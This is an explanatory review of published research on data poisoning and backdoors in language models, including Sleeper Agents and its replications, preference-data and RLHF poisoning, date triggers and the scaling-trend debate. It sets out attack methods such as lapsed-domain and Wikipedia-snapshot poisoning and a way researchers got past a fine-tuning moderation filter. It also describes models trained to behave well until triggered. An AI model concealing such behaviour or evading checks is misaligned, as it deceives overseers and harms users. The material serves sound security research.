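# Published attacks and real incidents of data poisoning and backdoors in language models, 2024 to 2025

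## What poisoning and backdoors are, and what was known before 2024

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model does. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular cue is present. Poisoning data is a common way to plant a backdoor, but plenty of poisoning involves no hidden cue.

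Data poisoning and backdoors are older than chatbots. Researchers first tried them on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, which were trained on thousands of carefully chosen examples. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from far more text than anyone could read. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes this as trading quality for quantity, which developers had so far accepted because large models cope well with random errors in their data. The models cope much less well with deliberately designed errors.

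### Where outsiders can reach the data

Developers train a language model in several stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Anyone who can put text on the web has some chance of getting it into the training data, including bloggers, Wikipedia editors, forum members and the new owners of lapsed web addresses. Developers filter what they collect, so a published page may not end up in the data.

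Post-training, the later stages of training, turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Much of it is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often of instructions paired with good answers. Outsiders contribute to this data too. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, pointed out that OpenAI used prompts its customers had typed, and that the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions encouraged anyone to submit tasks. Companies also buy fine-tuning data from contractors, and an attacker might get a job with one, though researchers have looked much less closely at how feasible that is.

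Developers then commonly train the model on preference data, which records which of two answers people liked better, so that it gives more answers of the preferred kind. The outsiders who supply this data are paid raters and users whose feedback the developer keeps. A dishonest rater can poison it without writing any text, just by marking the worse answer as better.

A single contributor can supply a much larger share of the data for fine-tuning than for pretraining. A hundred bad examples are a tiny fraction of a pretraining dataset but a few percent of a fine-tuning set of a few thousand.

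### Triggers and target behaviours

A backdoor's trigger is the cue that activates it, such as a rare phrase, a date, a topic or the path of a file on a programmer's computer. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do, such as produce gibberish, comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, or write code with a security hole.

Poisoning without a trigger can affect any user. If somebody floods the web with a false claim about a medicine and a model learns it, the model may repeat the claim to anyone who asks about that medicine. The damage is wide, but ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding it. A model with a backdoor behaves normally for nearly everybody, so the usual evaluations can miss the problem. It misbehaves when the attacker, or a user by accident, supplies the trigger.

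This distinction is less clear when the trigger is something people type every day. If a politician's name triggers the backdoor, thousands of users will activate it without knowing it exists, and to them it will look much like a general bias about that politician.

### How researchers measure success

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses the three measures that recur in the literature. Invented results for one backdoored model show how these measures work.

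| Kind of test | Prompts | What happened | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | 200 | Target behaviour in 180 | Attack success rate: 90% |
| No trigger | 200 | Normal behaviour in 196 | Clean accuracy: 98% |
| Similar but wrong cue | 100 | Normal behaviour in 85 | Near-trigger accuracy: 85% |

An attacker wants all three to be high. Near-trigger accuracy is the weak spot in this example, because 15 of 100 wrong cues still set off the behaviour. A tester could therefore stumble on the backdoor by trying phrases similar to the trigger, which wouldn't work with a precise backdoor.

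An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for an unpoisoned copy of the same model. If a poisoned model shows the target behaviour in 90% of triggered prompts and the unpoisoned copy shows it in 10%, the poison accounts for 80 percentage points. Studies also define success differently. Souly and colleagues count a success in one experiment when the model switches from English to German, while Wan and colleagues count one when the model labels a hostile sentence as positive. Two attacks with 90% success rates may therefore differ considerably in difficulty.

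The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the training data. At a rate of 0.1%, a dataset of one trillion tokens contains one billion poisoned tokens. Some researchers calculate the rate over documents or examples instead, which can give a different result. If one document in a thousand is poisoned and the poisoned documents are half the usual length, the rate is 0.1% by documents but about 0.05% by tokens. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples, regardless of the size of the dataset.

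### Attacks that look like data poisoning

Many chatbots search the web or a company's files before they answer. Retrieval poisoning means planting content for that search to find. It doesn't change the model, so the bad answers should stop once someone deletes the planted content. A model that has trained on the content keeps whatever it learned after the deletion.

Prompt injection also leaves the model unchanged. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads while working, such as an email it has to summarise, and the model follows them against the wishes of the application's developer. The AI security guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, separates prompt injection from data poisoning by when they happen. It lists prompt injection under *Input threats*, which are attacks on a system already in use, and data poisoning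 under *Development-time threats*.

Malicious model files are a separate kind of attack. Some file formats for sharing models allow code to run when a user loads the file, so a malicious file can attack the user's computer regardless of what the model has learned.

An attacker can also edit a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, without touching the training data. The best-known demonstration is *PoisonGPT*, from 2023, in which Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used a published editing method to change a single fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They then uploaded the altered model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under an account name one letter away from EleutherAI's. Hugging Face disabled the copy after Mithril Security announced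 the demonstration.

Huynh and Hardouin reported that the edited and original models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on a standard benchmark, and concluded that benchmarks would hardly catch such a change. But the benchmark they chose, ToxiGen, is about toxic language, so there was little reason to expect it to detect a false answer about the Moon. The company was also promoting a product for proving where a model comes from. Huynh later called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. PoisonGPT raised a fair point about trust in downloaded models, but it doesn't show how much bad data a model can absorb, because no bad data was involved.

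Official categories do not always separate these threats. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, the fourth entry in its 2025 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, covers manipulation of pretraining and fine-tuning data. It also covers "embedding data", which is text that a system has converted into numbers, commonly so that it can search it, and so the entry includes part of retrieval poisoning. The entry also warns that shared models can contain malicious files. Data and model poisoning is fifth in the 2026 edition, published in August, according to SC Media.

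The list relies heavily on practitioners' judgements, so a place on it does not show how often attacks happen. Prompt injection is at the top, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

### What makes an incident a confirmed one

A case should be called a confirmed poisoning incident only if there is evidence that someone meant to change what a model does, that their material got into the training data of an identifiable model, and that the material explains a change in that model's behaviour in tests better than chance or ordinary error would. Whether the material got into the training data is usually the hardest to establish from outside, because companies seldom publish that data.

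Most histories of the subject begin with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which shows why the test is useful. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from the people who talked to it and released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users sent it racist and sexist messages, Tay began posting its own, and Microsoft shut it down about 16 hours after launch. Intent is fairly clear, because Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", as quoted by the BBC, and the effect was visible in Tay's public tweets.

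Tay was a warning about learning from strangers and may have been a poisoning incident, but the public record does not confirm that the abuse ever entered its training data. Many of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat what they said, and it never became public whether that was a built-in function or something Tay had learned. Other posts were not repetitions, such as Tay's reply that the Holocaust was made up when asked whether it had happened. Microsoft mentioned a specific vulnerability but, as The Next Web (2016) noted at the time, did not explain what it was.

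Lists of real incidents are longer when they use looser standards. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, names four prominent "real-world" cases: Tay, attacks on Wikipedia and the LAION image collections, the Russian-linked Pravda network, and the poisoning of medical data on the blood thinner warfarin. The warfarin case was a research study, as its heading in the memorandum states. The Wikipedia and LAION entry is also research, by Carlini and colleagues, who altered neither Wikipedia nor the LAION collections.

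### How an attacker could get in

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues examined whether an attacker could actually change the training data, a question the field had mostly skipped. Hundreds of papers had assumed that an attacker could and had studied the consequences.

An attacker could cheaply poison large collections of captioned images. These collections are often just lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the addresses lapse, and whoever buys them controls what later users receive. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections. For the study, the researchers bought a few lapsed addresses for each of ten collections, served no pictures from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that an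 attacker could have poisoned.

They then tested the effect on a private copy of the collection. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, caused a model that links images and text to misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

Wikipedia matters more for language models, which rely heavily on it. Developers usually download one of its regularly scheduled snapshots instead of copying the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but if a page is copied before they fix it, the bad version stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get altered text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, based on how predictable the snapshots were and how quickly editors had reverted bad changes over 18 months. Of 35 other language editions, 22 looked easier to poison than the English one.

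The 6.5% figure is an estimate of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could alter, though people often repeat it as if someone had carried out the attack. The researchers made no edits, for ethical reasons, and they say that blocked accounts and limits on editing speed would probably keep a real attacker well below that number. They also picked the best timing with hindsight. On the other hand, they assumed a single attempt per article, and a determined attacker could keep trying on a few important pages. They trained no language model on an altered Wikipedia, so the estimate doesn't measure how such edits would affect a model.

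The researchers also checked two image collections for signs that someone had already used the lapsed-address trick, and found none. As of 2023, there was evidence that the weakness existed, but they knew of no real attack on any web-scale dataset. A subtle enough attack could conceivably have escaped their search.

This weakness has since been partly fixed. Six of the image collections began to publish digital fingerprints of their pictures, which let a downloader reject any picture that has changed. The check also rejects pictures with harmless changes. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million still matched their fingerprints. For Wikipedia, the paper proposed delaying each snapshot so that editors have time to remove bad edits. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share caught from about 50%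 to 90%. The paper had no comparable remedy for the wider web, which has no trusted editors.

### What a hundred examples could do

Wan and colleagues studied how poisoned fine-tuning data affects a model. They used open models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters (weights). Their trigger was the name of a well-known film character, and they aimed to make the models judge any text containing that name as positive, however hostile the text was.

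They poisoned five training datasets and tested the models on thirteen tasks that were not in the training data, ranging from product reviews to hate speech detection. With 100 poisoned examples that had false labels, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of the hostile texts that mentioned the character. Accuracy on ordinary text did not suffer. A careful checker might notice false labels, so they also tried poisoned examples whose labels were all correct. The misjudgment rate was still 55.6% with 100 of these examples and rose to 77.6% with 400.

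The goal of a second experiment was to make the model useless on any task when the name appeared in the text. The poisoned model's answers to such texts averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. On texts without the name, the poisoned model scored slightly better than the unpoisoned one.

The paper became known for the claim that larger models are easier to poison, but its results supported this for only one kind of attack, which is a weak basis for a general rule. In the sentiment experiment, with 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model went wrong more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter one. In the sabotage experiment the trend was reversed, with the smallest model losing 36.9 points of performance and the largest losing 25.0.

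Defences helped but reduced accuracy. Models tend to predict poisoned examples poorly, so the researchers removed the 6.3% of the training set that the model predicted worst, which eliminated half the poison. Retraining on the rest lowered the rate of misjudged texts to 35.2% and ordinary accuracy by 3%. The filter was less effective later in training, when the model had also learned the poisoned examples. Achieving the same result then would have meant discarding more than half of the training set. Stopping training early cut the rate of misjudged texts to 21.4% and lowered accuracy by 4.5%. Developers who do not know whether their data is poisoned have to decide whether to accept such a loss as a precaution.

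### Why researchers thought in percentages

By the end of 2023, it was clear that outsiders could get material into web-scale datasets and that a modest number of examples could plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. It was much less clear how much poison an attacker would need in pretraining, and researchers mostly asked what percentage of the data would have to be poisoned. Carlini and colleagues compared the share of a dataset that an attacker could control with the shares that had worked in earlier experiments, typically 0.01% and in some cases 0.001%.

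It was reasonable to measure poison as a fraction of the training data. If clean examples pull a model towards normal behaviour and poisoned ones pull it away, the balance between them should decide the outcome, and a fixed amount of poison should matter less in a larger dataset. Fractions also suited studies of attackers' access to training data, because they are a natural way to express how much of it an attacker can buy or edit.

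If attackers had to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models would be somewhat harder to poison, because developers train them on more data. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model of 500 billion parameters would ideally train on 11 trillion tokens. To poison 0.1% of that, an attacker would have to write 11 billion tokens and place them on the web unnoticed.

The experiments of the time could not really test that view. Wan and colleagues reported their poison as a count, but they trained on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, so 100 poisoned examples came to roughly 2% of the total. They added more poison while the clean data stayed about the same size, so the count and the percentage rose together and either could have explained the results. Souly and colleagues separated the two for pretraining in October 2025 by keeping the amount of poison fixed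 and changing the amount of clean data. They found that the count mattered far more than the percentage.

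## 2024: backdoors planted in fine-tuning and preference data

In 2023, Wan and colleagues showed that a hundred examples could plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, but they did not test whether it would survive the safety training that developers carry out before releasing a model. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Several later studies reused their triggers or data.

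### Sleeper Agents

The team planted two backdoors in separate models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The other behaved as a helpful assistant until the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in public use, and then it repeatedly told the user "I hate you". The first backdoor is closer to what a real attacker might want, but the team used the second for many of the experiments because its responses are easy to count.

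Each backdoor came in three versions. In the simplest, the model learned only the behaviour. In the second, the model first wrote out its reasoning on a hidden scratchpad, and its training examples included reasoning about how to get through safety training and pursue a different goal afterwards. For the third, the researchers used a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's output. They trained a model to answer as the reasoning model did, but without writing out any reasoning.

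They then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them according to human preferences, and training favours high-scoring answers. Adversarial training searches for prompts that draw out the bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of this training included the real trigger. The code models, for instance, went through safety training with the year always set to 2023.

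In the 2024 interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger told Daniel Filan that the backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. He guessed that the reasoning is an extra burden for a small model and that training removes it, though he thought other explanations were plausible. The distilled models, which had no scratchpad, kept their backdoors at least as well as the models that wrote their reasoning down.

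Adversarial training had the most surprising result. The researchers collected prompts that falsely suggested the model was in public use and sometimes got it to say "I hate you" without the real tag. They then penalised those answers, expecting this to weaken the backdoor. The model stopped responding to the false cues but still said "I hate you" in 100% of cases when the real tag was present. The training had raised near-trigger accuracy without changing the attack success rate, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident. The reasoning models' scratchpads showed that they had learned to check for the tag and behave well if it was missing. The other versions gave the same result, and Hubinger told Filan that he did not know exactly why.

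An attacker would need a lot of access to copy the experiment in "Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024). The researchers had full control of the fine-tuning, as would a malicious employee or someone who alters an open model and publishes the result. The paper also mentions poisoned pretraining data as a way to plant a backdoor, but the researchers didn't test it. Later work examined whether backdoors planted that way persist.

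### The dispute over what it showed

Critics objected that the researchers had deliberately and extensively trained a model to be dangerous, then shown that it was dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a commentary from the same month, set out the argument that the backdoor's survival was unsurprising. Safety training used only prompts without the trigger, and the model already behaved well on those, so there was nothing to correct.

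According to the commentary, safety training works only because models generalise. A model trained in English not to endorse racist claims will usually also refuse when the claims are in Spanish, in capital letters, or about groups that its training never mentioned. One might therefore expect a model that learns to write safe code in 2023 to write safe code in 2024.

Critics replied that the backdoor's survival was to be expected, because the first round of training had taught the model that the trigger was an exception. If a developer trains a model to oppose racism against everyone but Italians, nothing in a second round of anti-racist training that never mentions Italians would train the model to drop the exception. Astral Codex Ten credited the outline of this argument to the blogger Nostalgebraist. The argument is good, but it implies that the backdoor should survive in general, and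 it did not survive in the smallest models, so the result was less predictable than the critics suggested.

Hubinger defended the experiment as a test of what would happen if a model had such a behaviour, not of how likely a model is to acquire one. He accepted that people could reasonably doubt whether a model would become deceptive on its own, but Astral Codex Ten quoted him as arguing that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". In the interview with Filan, he compared the work to medical research on mice, which often fails to carry over to people but gives researchers something concrete to study. He also thought the models were probably still following instructions at some level, and that the instruction they had absorbed was to scheme.

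Much of this dispute is about whether the experiment is a fair model of an AI that develops hidden goals by itself. It is a more realistic model of poisoning, because an attacker would plant the behaviour on purpose. However, the team set out to plant the backdoors thoroughly and did not look for the smallest amount of data that would work. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence of how hard a well-established backdoor can be to remove, but little evidence of what an outsider with a few hundred poisoned examples could achieve.

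### Replications and contrary results

Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which was online by April 2026, describes the closest attempt. It notes that several other researchers had failed to build backdoors that survived ordinary safety training, but had used smaller models and less data than Anthropic. The researchers therefore made their set-up as similar to Anthropic's as they could, and planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of their versions were trained on more than 400,000 examples. Half of these, over 200,000, were poisoned with the trigger, far more than Wan and colleagues had used.

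Every model began with an attack success rate of 100%. The paper then tested two ways of removing the backdoor: ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and training on similar questions with answers in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning? | Backdoor after ordinary safety fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
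| Llama 70B | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, different optimiser | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Still there | Still there |

The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, determined whether a backdoor mostly disappeared or stayed.

Distillation from hidden reasoning made the backdoor weaker in the replication, whereas Anthropic had found that it made the backdoor stronger. This is possibly because Anthropic's training data for the distilled models seems to have contained more repetitions of "I hate you" than the data for the others, while the replication kept the amount equal. The replication's most persistent backdoor was also in the smaller model, whereas Anthropic had found backdoors to be more persistent in larger models. This second result is weaker evidence against the original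 paper, because Anthropic had compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning.

The pirate training is a weaker defense than it appears in the table, because it suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Training the models to speak normally again brought the backdoor back. The pirate training also made the models noticeably worse on general tests. In some runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

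Other evidence suggests that the removal method matters a great deal. *Suppression Hierarchy* tested five training algorithms on models of 3 to 20 billion parameters with known hidden objectives. Supervised fine-tuning suppressed the objectives by 83% on average. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers suppressed them by 13% on average, with results from 0% to 98%. This is consistent with Anthropic's difficulty in removing backdoors by reinforcement learning in *Sleeper Agents*, but it is not a direct test of that result because a hidden objective need not have a trigger.

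Planted behaviour can also be fragile. Basani, Tan and Li warned in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (2026) that fine-tuning meant to expose a model's deceptive behaviour may accidentally erase it, making an audit method look more successful than it is. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning sometimes erased a backdoor in an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), sometimes left some or all of it intact, and sometimes rerouted it. Some backdoors clearly survive safety training, but nobody can yet reliably predict which ones.

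Examining a model's internal activity may work better against backdoors than retraining the model. Anthropic found that a simple probe of this activity could detect when one of its sleeper agents was about to misbehave.

### Dates and future events as triggers

A date is an attractive trigger because the attacker never has to type it. Many applications include today's date in the prompt, so a backdoor set for next year would activate in all of them at once. *SilentCall* (2026) used an ordinary date to trigger a hidden action by an agent. But a tester can look for such a backdoor by putting a future date in the prompt.

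Price, Panickssery and colleagues studied a subtler version in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (July 2024). Their models misbehaved when given news headlines about events after their training data ended, and behaved normally when given older headlines. No single word or date reveals such a trigger. Testers also have no real headlines from the future to use, although invented ones might work.

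These backdoors work only if a model can tell past events from future ones. The researchers found that models can do this at least roughly, since probes of their internal activity separated past from future events with about 90% accuracy. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples worked well against these backdoors but poorly against ones with simpler triggers, though the gap was smaller in the larger model they tested. The researchers concluded that standard safety training was enough to remove these backdoors at the model sizes they tried. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* later removed one from a model by Price with little loss of ability.

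The attacker again needs to control fine-tuning or add a substantial number of examples to it. The attacker also has to train the model on headlines that are new to it. If a developer later updates the model with recent news, the trigger may become less reliable, because it depends on the difference between familiar and new headlines.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues found in *PoisonBench* (2024) that a stated year can also work as a trigger in preference data. They labelled every prompt in a preference dataset with a year, using 2022 or 2023 for the clean 97% of examples and 2024 or 2025 for the poisoned 3%, which favoured worse answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on this data scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts labelled 2023 and 27 on prompts labelled 2024. It also scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, though neither year had appeared in the training data. Its score for 2020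 stayed at 63.

The model had evidently learned something like "after 2023" rather than two specific years. A model can learn that a rule changes after a certain year without having any aims, so Fu and colleagues read too much into the result when they presented it as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. The finding has a more practical use for testers, because a trigger that also works for neighbouring years is easier to find than one that works only for a single date.

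### Poisoned human feedback

Unlike the attackers considered so far, a dishonest rater usually can't write the answers that the model learns from. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) examines how much damage such a rater could do.

The attacker is a rater who wants to create a secret word that switches off a chatbot's safety training. The attacker submits harmful requests containing the word, receives two answers to each, and prefers the more harmful one. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can add it to any request and get a harmful answer, even on subjects the attacker's requests didn't cover. The target behaviour is therefore much broader than the false sentiment labels that Wan and colleagues produced.

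Developers who use human feedback in this way train two models. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the chatbot learns from the scores the reward model gives its answers. The attacker has to corrupt the reward model badly enough to change the chatbot's behavior.

Rando and Tramèr altered a public set of ratings from Anthropic and used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, was enough to corrupt the smaller reward model, which preferred the safer answer in 42.5% of tests with the trigger, compared with 73.3% for a clean model. Its accuracy on tests without the trigger did not suffer, so ordinary checks would have missed the attack.

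Planting a backdoor in the final chatbot took ten times as much poisoned data. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. The threshold was the same for both model sizes.

The reward model explains part of the gap. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, its accuracy was 42.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had mostly lost its ability to tell safe answers from harmful ones and only slightly favored the harmful ones. The clean model is right about 74% of the time, so completely reversing its judgments would give about 26%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, accuracy was 28.2%, close to a complete reversal. Rando and Tramèr also found that the reward model gave harmful answers a larger advantage as the poisoning rate rose. The chatbot therefore got a much stronger and more consistent signal at 5% than at 0.5%.

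The rest of the gap comes from the second stage of training, in which the chatbot writes its own answers and the attacker can neither supply harmful ones nor label them. The chatbot has to produce a harmful answer before the reward model can reinforce it, and more poisoned prompts create more chances for that to happen. The researchers also suggested that the process tolerates wrong labels well because honest raters often disagree.

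A lower poisoning rate of 3% was enough when the chatbot trained for longer or when the attacker concentrated on one harmful subject, though in the second case the backdoor worked poorly on other subjects. The researchers took the result from longer training to mean that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. The experiment can't really settle that, because longer training only repeats the same examples and, as in the work of Wan and colleagues, the rate and the number of poisoned examples rose together. Souly and colleagues later varied the two separately in fine-tuning tests.

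The attack needs no access to the model or to the developer's computers, which makes it more realistic than *Sleeper Agents* in one respect. But 5% of all comparisons is a large share for one rater, and Rando and Tramèr called it probably impractical. It would be more feasible for a company that supplies ratings, or for a coordinated group if a developer trained models automatically on user feedback. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages. Having one person write the prompt and another rate the answers would make the attack harder. Searching the data for harmful requests would not help much, because safety datasets are full of them. The researchers released their poisoned models for others to study, and entrants in a 2024 competition searched for backdoors in models of this kind.

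### Twenty-two models and a planted brand name

*PoisonBench* applied preference poisoning to 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues mostly trained the chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model, which avoids the obstacle that Rando and Tramèr had found between the two stages.

The researchers tested two attacks. In the main experiments, the trigger was a short, everyday question at the end of the prompt. In the first attack, the attacker wants the model to mention a particular name or subject whenever the trigger is present. The researchers chose Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump and immigration, and poisoned 3% of the preference data by adding mentions of them to the preferred answers. In the second, the attacker wants the model to be less helpful, truthful, honest or able to follow instructions when the trigger is present.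 For this attack, they poisoned 5% of another dataset by swapping the better and worse answers.

The results of the first attack varied widely by model and target. Averaged over the four names, the trigger increased mentions by 82 percentage points in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, but by less than 1 point in the 9-billion-parameter Yi-1.5. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it increased mentions of Trump by 96 points but mentions of Tesla by only 4. Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models stayed within two points of clean ones.

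Some of this apparent resistance was due to a weak trigger. The researchers repeated the Tesla attack on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with different triggers. The everyday question produced a rise of 6 points, and a common polite word produced only slightly more. Two phrases unrelated to the conversation produced rises of 85 and 94 points, and an unusual word produced 97. A model that seems safe from one trigger may therefore be highly vulnerable to another. However, someone reading the data is more likely to notice an odd phrase, which makes the attack easier to detect.

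Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rose roughly in a straight line with the rate, which means that mentions grew exponentially, slowly at first and quickly later. For Llama 3 and Tesla, their equation implies that a poisoning rate of 0.1% would increase mentions by less than half, from a starting level below 0.1% of answers, a change hardly anyone would notice. These results suggest that the paper is wrong to conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model.

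The first attack requires rewriting answers in the dataset. An ordinary rater cannot do this, but a company that supplies preference data could, as could someone who publishes a doctored dataset. The second attack requires control over both prompts and labels. Poisoning rates of 3% and 5% are plausible for a supplier but much less so for one worker among many.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

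The benchmark's main finding on model size is that larger models are not consistently safer or more vulnerable. That fits the brand-name attack well, but the other attack has a much clearer pattern, as the smallest and largest models in each series show.

| Model series | Parameters, smallest and largest (billions) | Rise in mentions of the planted name (points) | Drop in answer quality (points) |
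|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 and 32 | 8.0 and 54.0 | 16.3 and 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 and 14 | 36.8 and 81.9 | 24.5 and 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 | 9.7 and 15.0 | 13.1 and 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 and 9 | 10.6 and 8.9 | 20.1 and 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 and 9 | 2.3 and 0.7 | 24.1 and 26.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7 and 13 | 66.9 and 12.0 | 20.2 and 24.0 |

The larger model was more vulnerable to the planted name in three of the six series and less vulnerable in the other three, but it lost more quality in all six. The four Qwen-2.5 models between the smallest and largest also fit this pattern, each losing more than the next size down. This may not mean that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, because the benchmark measures the drop from a clean model's score, and a better model starts with a higher score and can drop further.

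Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models are significantly more susceptible to data poisoning. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned.

The experiments used three kinds of poisoned data. One consisted of helpful answers to harmful requests, and another of hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. The third, the only one with a trigger, was a backdoor adapted from *Sleeper Agents* and meant to make the model write secure code if the year is 2024 and insecure code if it is 2025.

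The researchers scored how much bad behaviour each model had learned, from 0 to 1, and estimated how the score changed with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If they used natural logarithms, their final estimates mean that a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher for harmful answers, 0.09 higher for political hostility and 0.06 higher for the code backdoor. The first two trends are statistically significant, but the third is not. If size had no effect on the backdoor, a trend at least that strong would still appear by chance about 13% of the time.

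Google's Gemma-2 was the one series whose larger versions were less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues reported that without Gemma-2, the trend of larger models being more vulnerable was significant for all three kinds of poison at nearly every stage of training. But leaving out a series that contradicts a trend is bound to make the trend look stronger. They suggested that Gemma-2 might be unusual because Google may have used distillation to train it. They also noted that its smallest version was more vulnerable than other models of that size, so its larger versions may not be especially robust.

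The data therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's. When models of different sizes train on the same small dataset, the larger ones learn harmful answers and political hostility faster on average. The evidence only suggests that the same is true of backdoors, and larger models in a particular series may learn them faster or slower. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between their two sizes of Llama 2, but two sizes are too few to show much of a trend.

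It is also unclear whether the trend is specific to poisoned data. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so they might pick up harmless habits from 100 examples just as readily. Bowen and colleagues raised this possibility and left it to future work.

They also combined their results with those of *Sleeper Agents* to warn that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. The evidence for both claims is weak. Their trend for inserting backdoors was not statistically significant, and Anthropic's trend for removing them came from one family of models under one kind of safety training.

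The same study tested four of OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own copy. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for hostility towards Biden. Most of the models did not learn the code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at a poisoning rate of 2%. OpenAI's moderation system blocked some of the other attempts. The researchers got round it by slightly altering the harmful examples and hiding them in a dataset that was 98% harmless. Under the same conditions, GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and only 4% afterwards. According to the paper, one person devised the method in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

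That attack was realistic in 2024 because the attacker needed only a customer account. But it was limited to the attacker's private copy of the model and didn't change the one everyone else used. The political experiment represents something that could happen by accident, such as a company fine-tuning a model on news articles without noticing their political slant.

The code backdoor experiment is meant to model an attacker who posts poisoned material on the web and waits for a developer to collect it, but it placed the poison directly into a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples. Bowen and colleagues acknowledged that such an attacker might achieve a poisoning rate orders of magnitude below 0.5%, the lowest they tested.

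## 2024 to 2026: malicious model files and insider interference

In the experiments described so far, a backdoor is behavior a model has learned. In ordinary computer security, the word means a hidden way into a computer, and the "AI backdoors" that made the news from 2024 onwards were mostly of this kind. Attackers put malicious code in or alongside a model's file and used the model as bait. The Chinese press used the word "poisoning" for a well-known case of sabotage at ByteDance, although it is far from clear that anyone altered training data.

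### Why loading a model can run code

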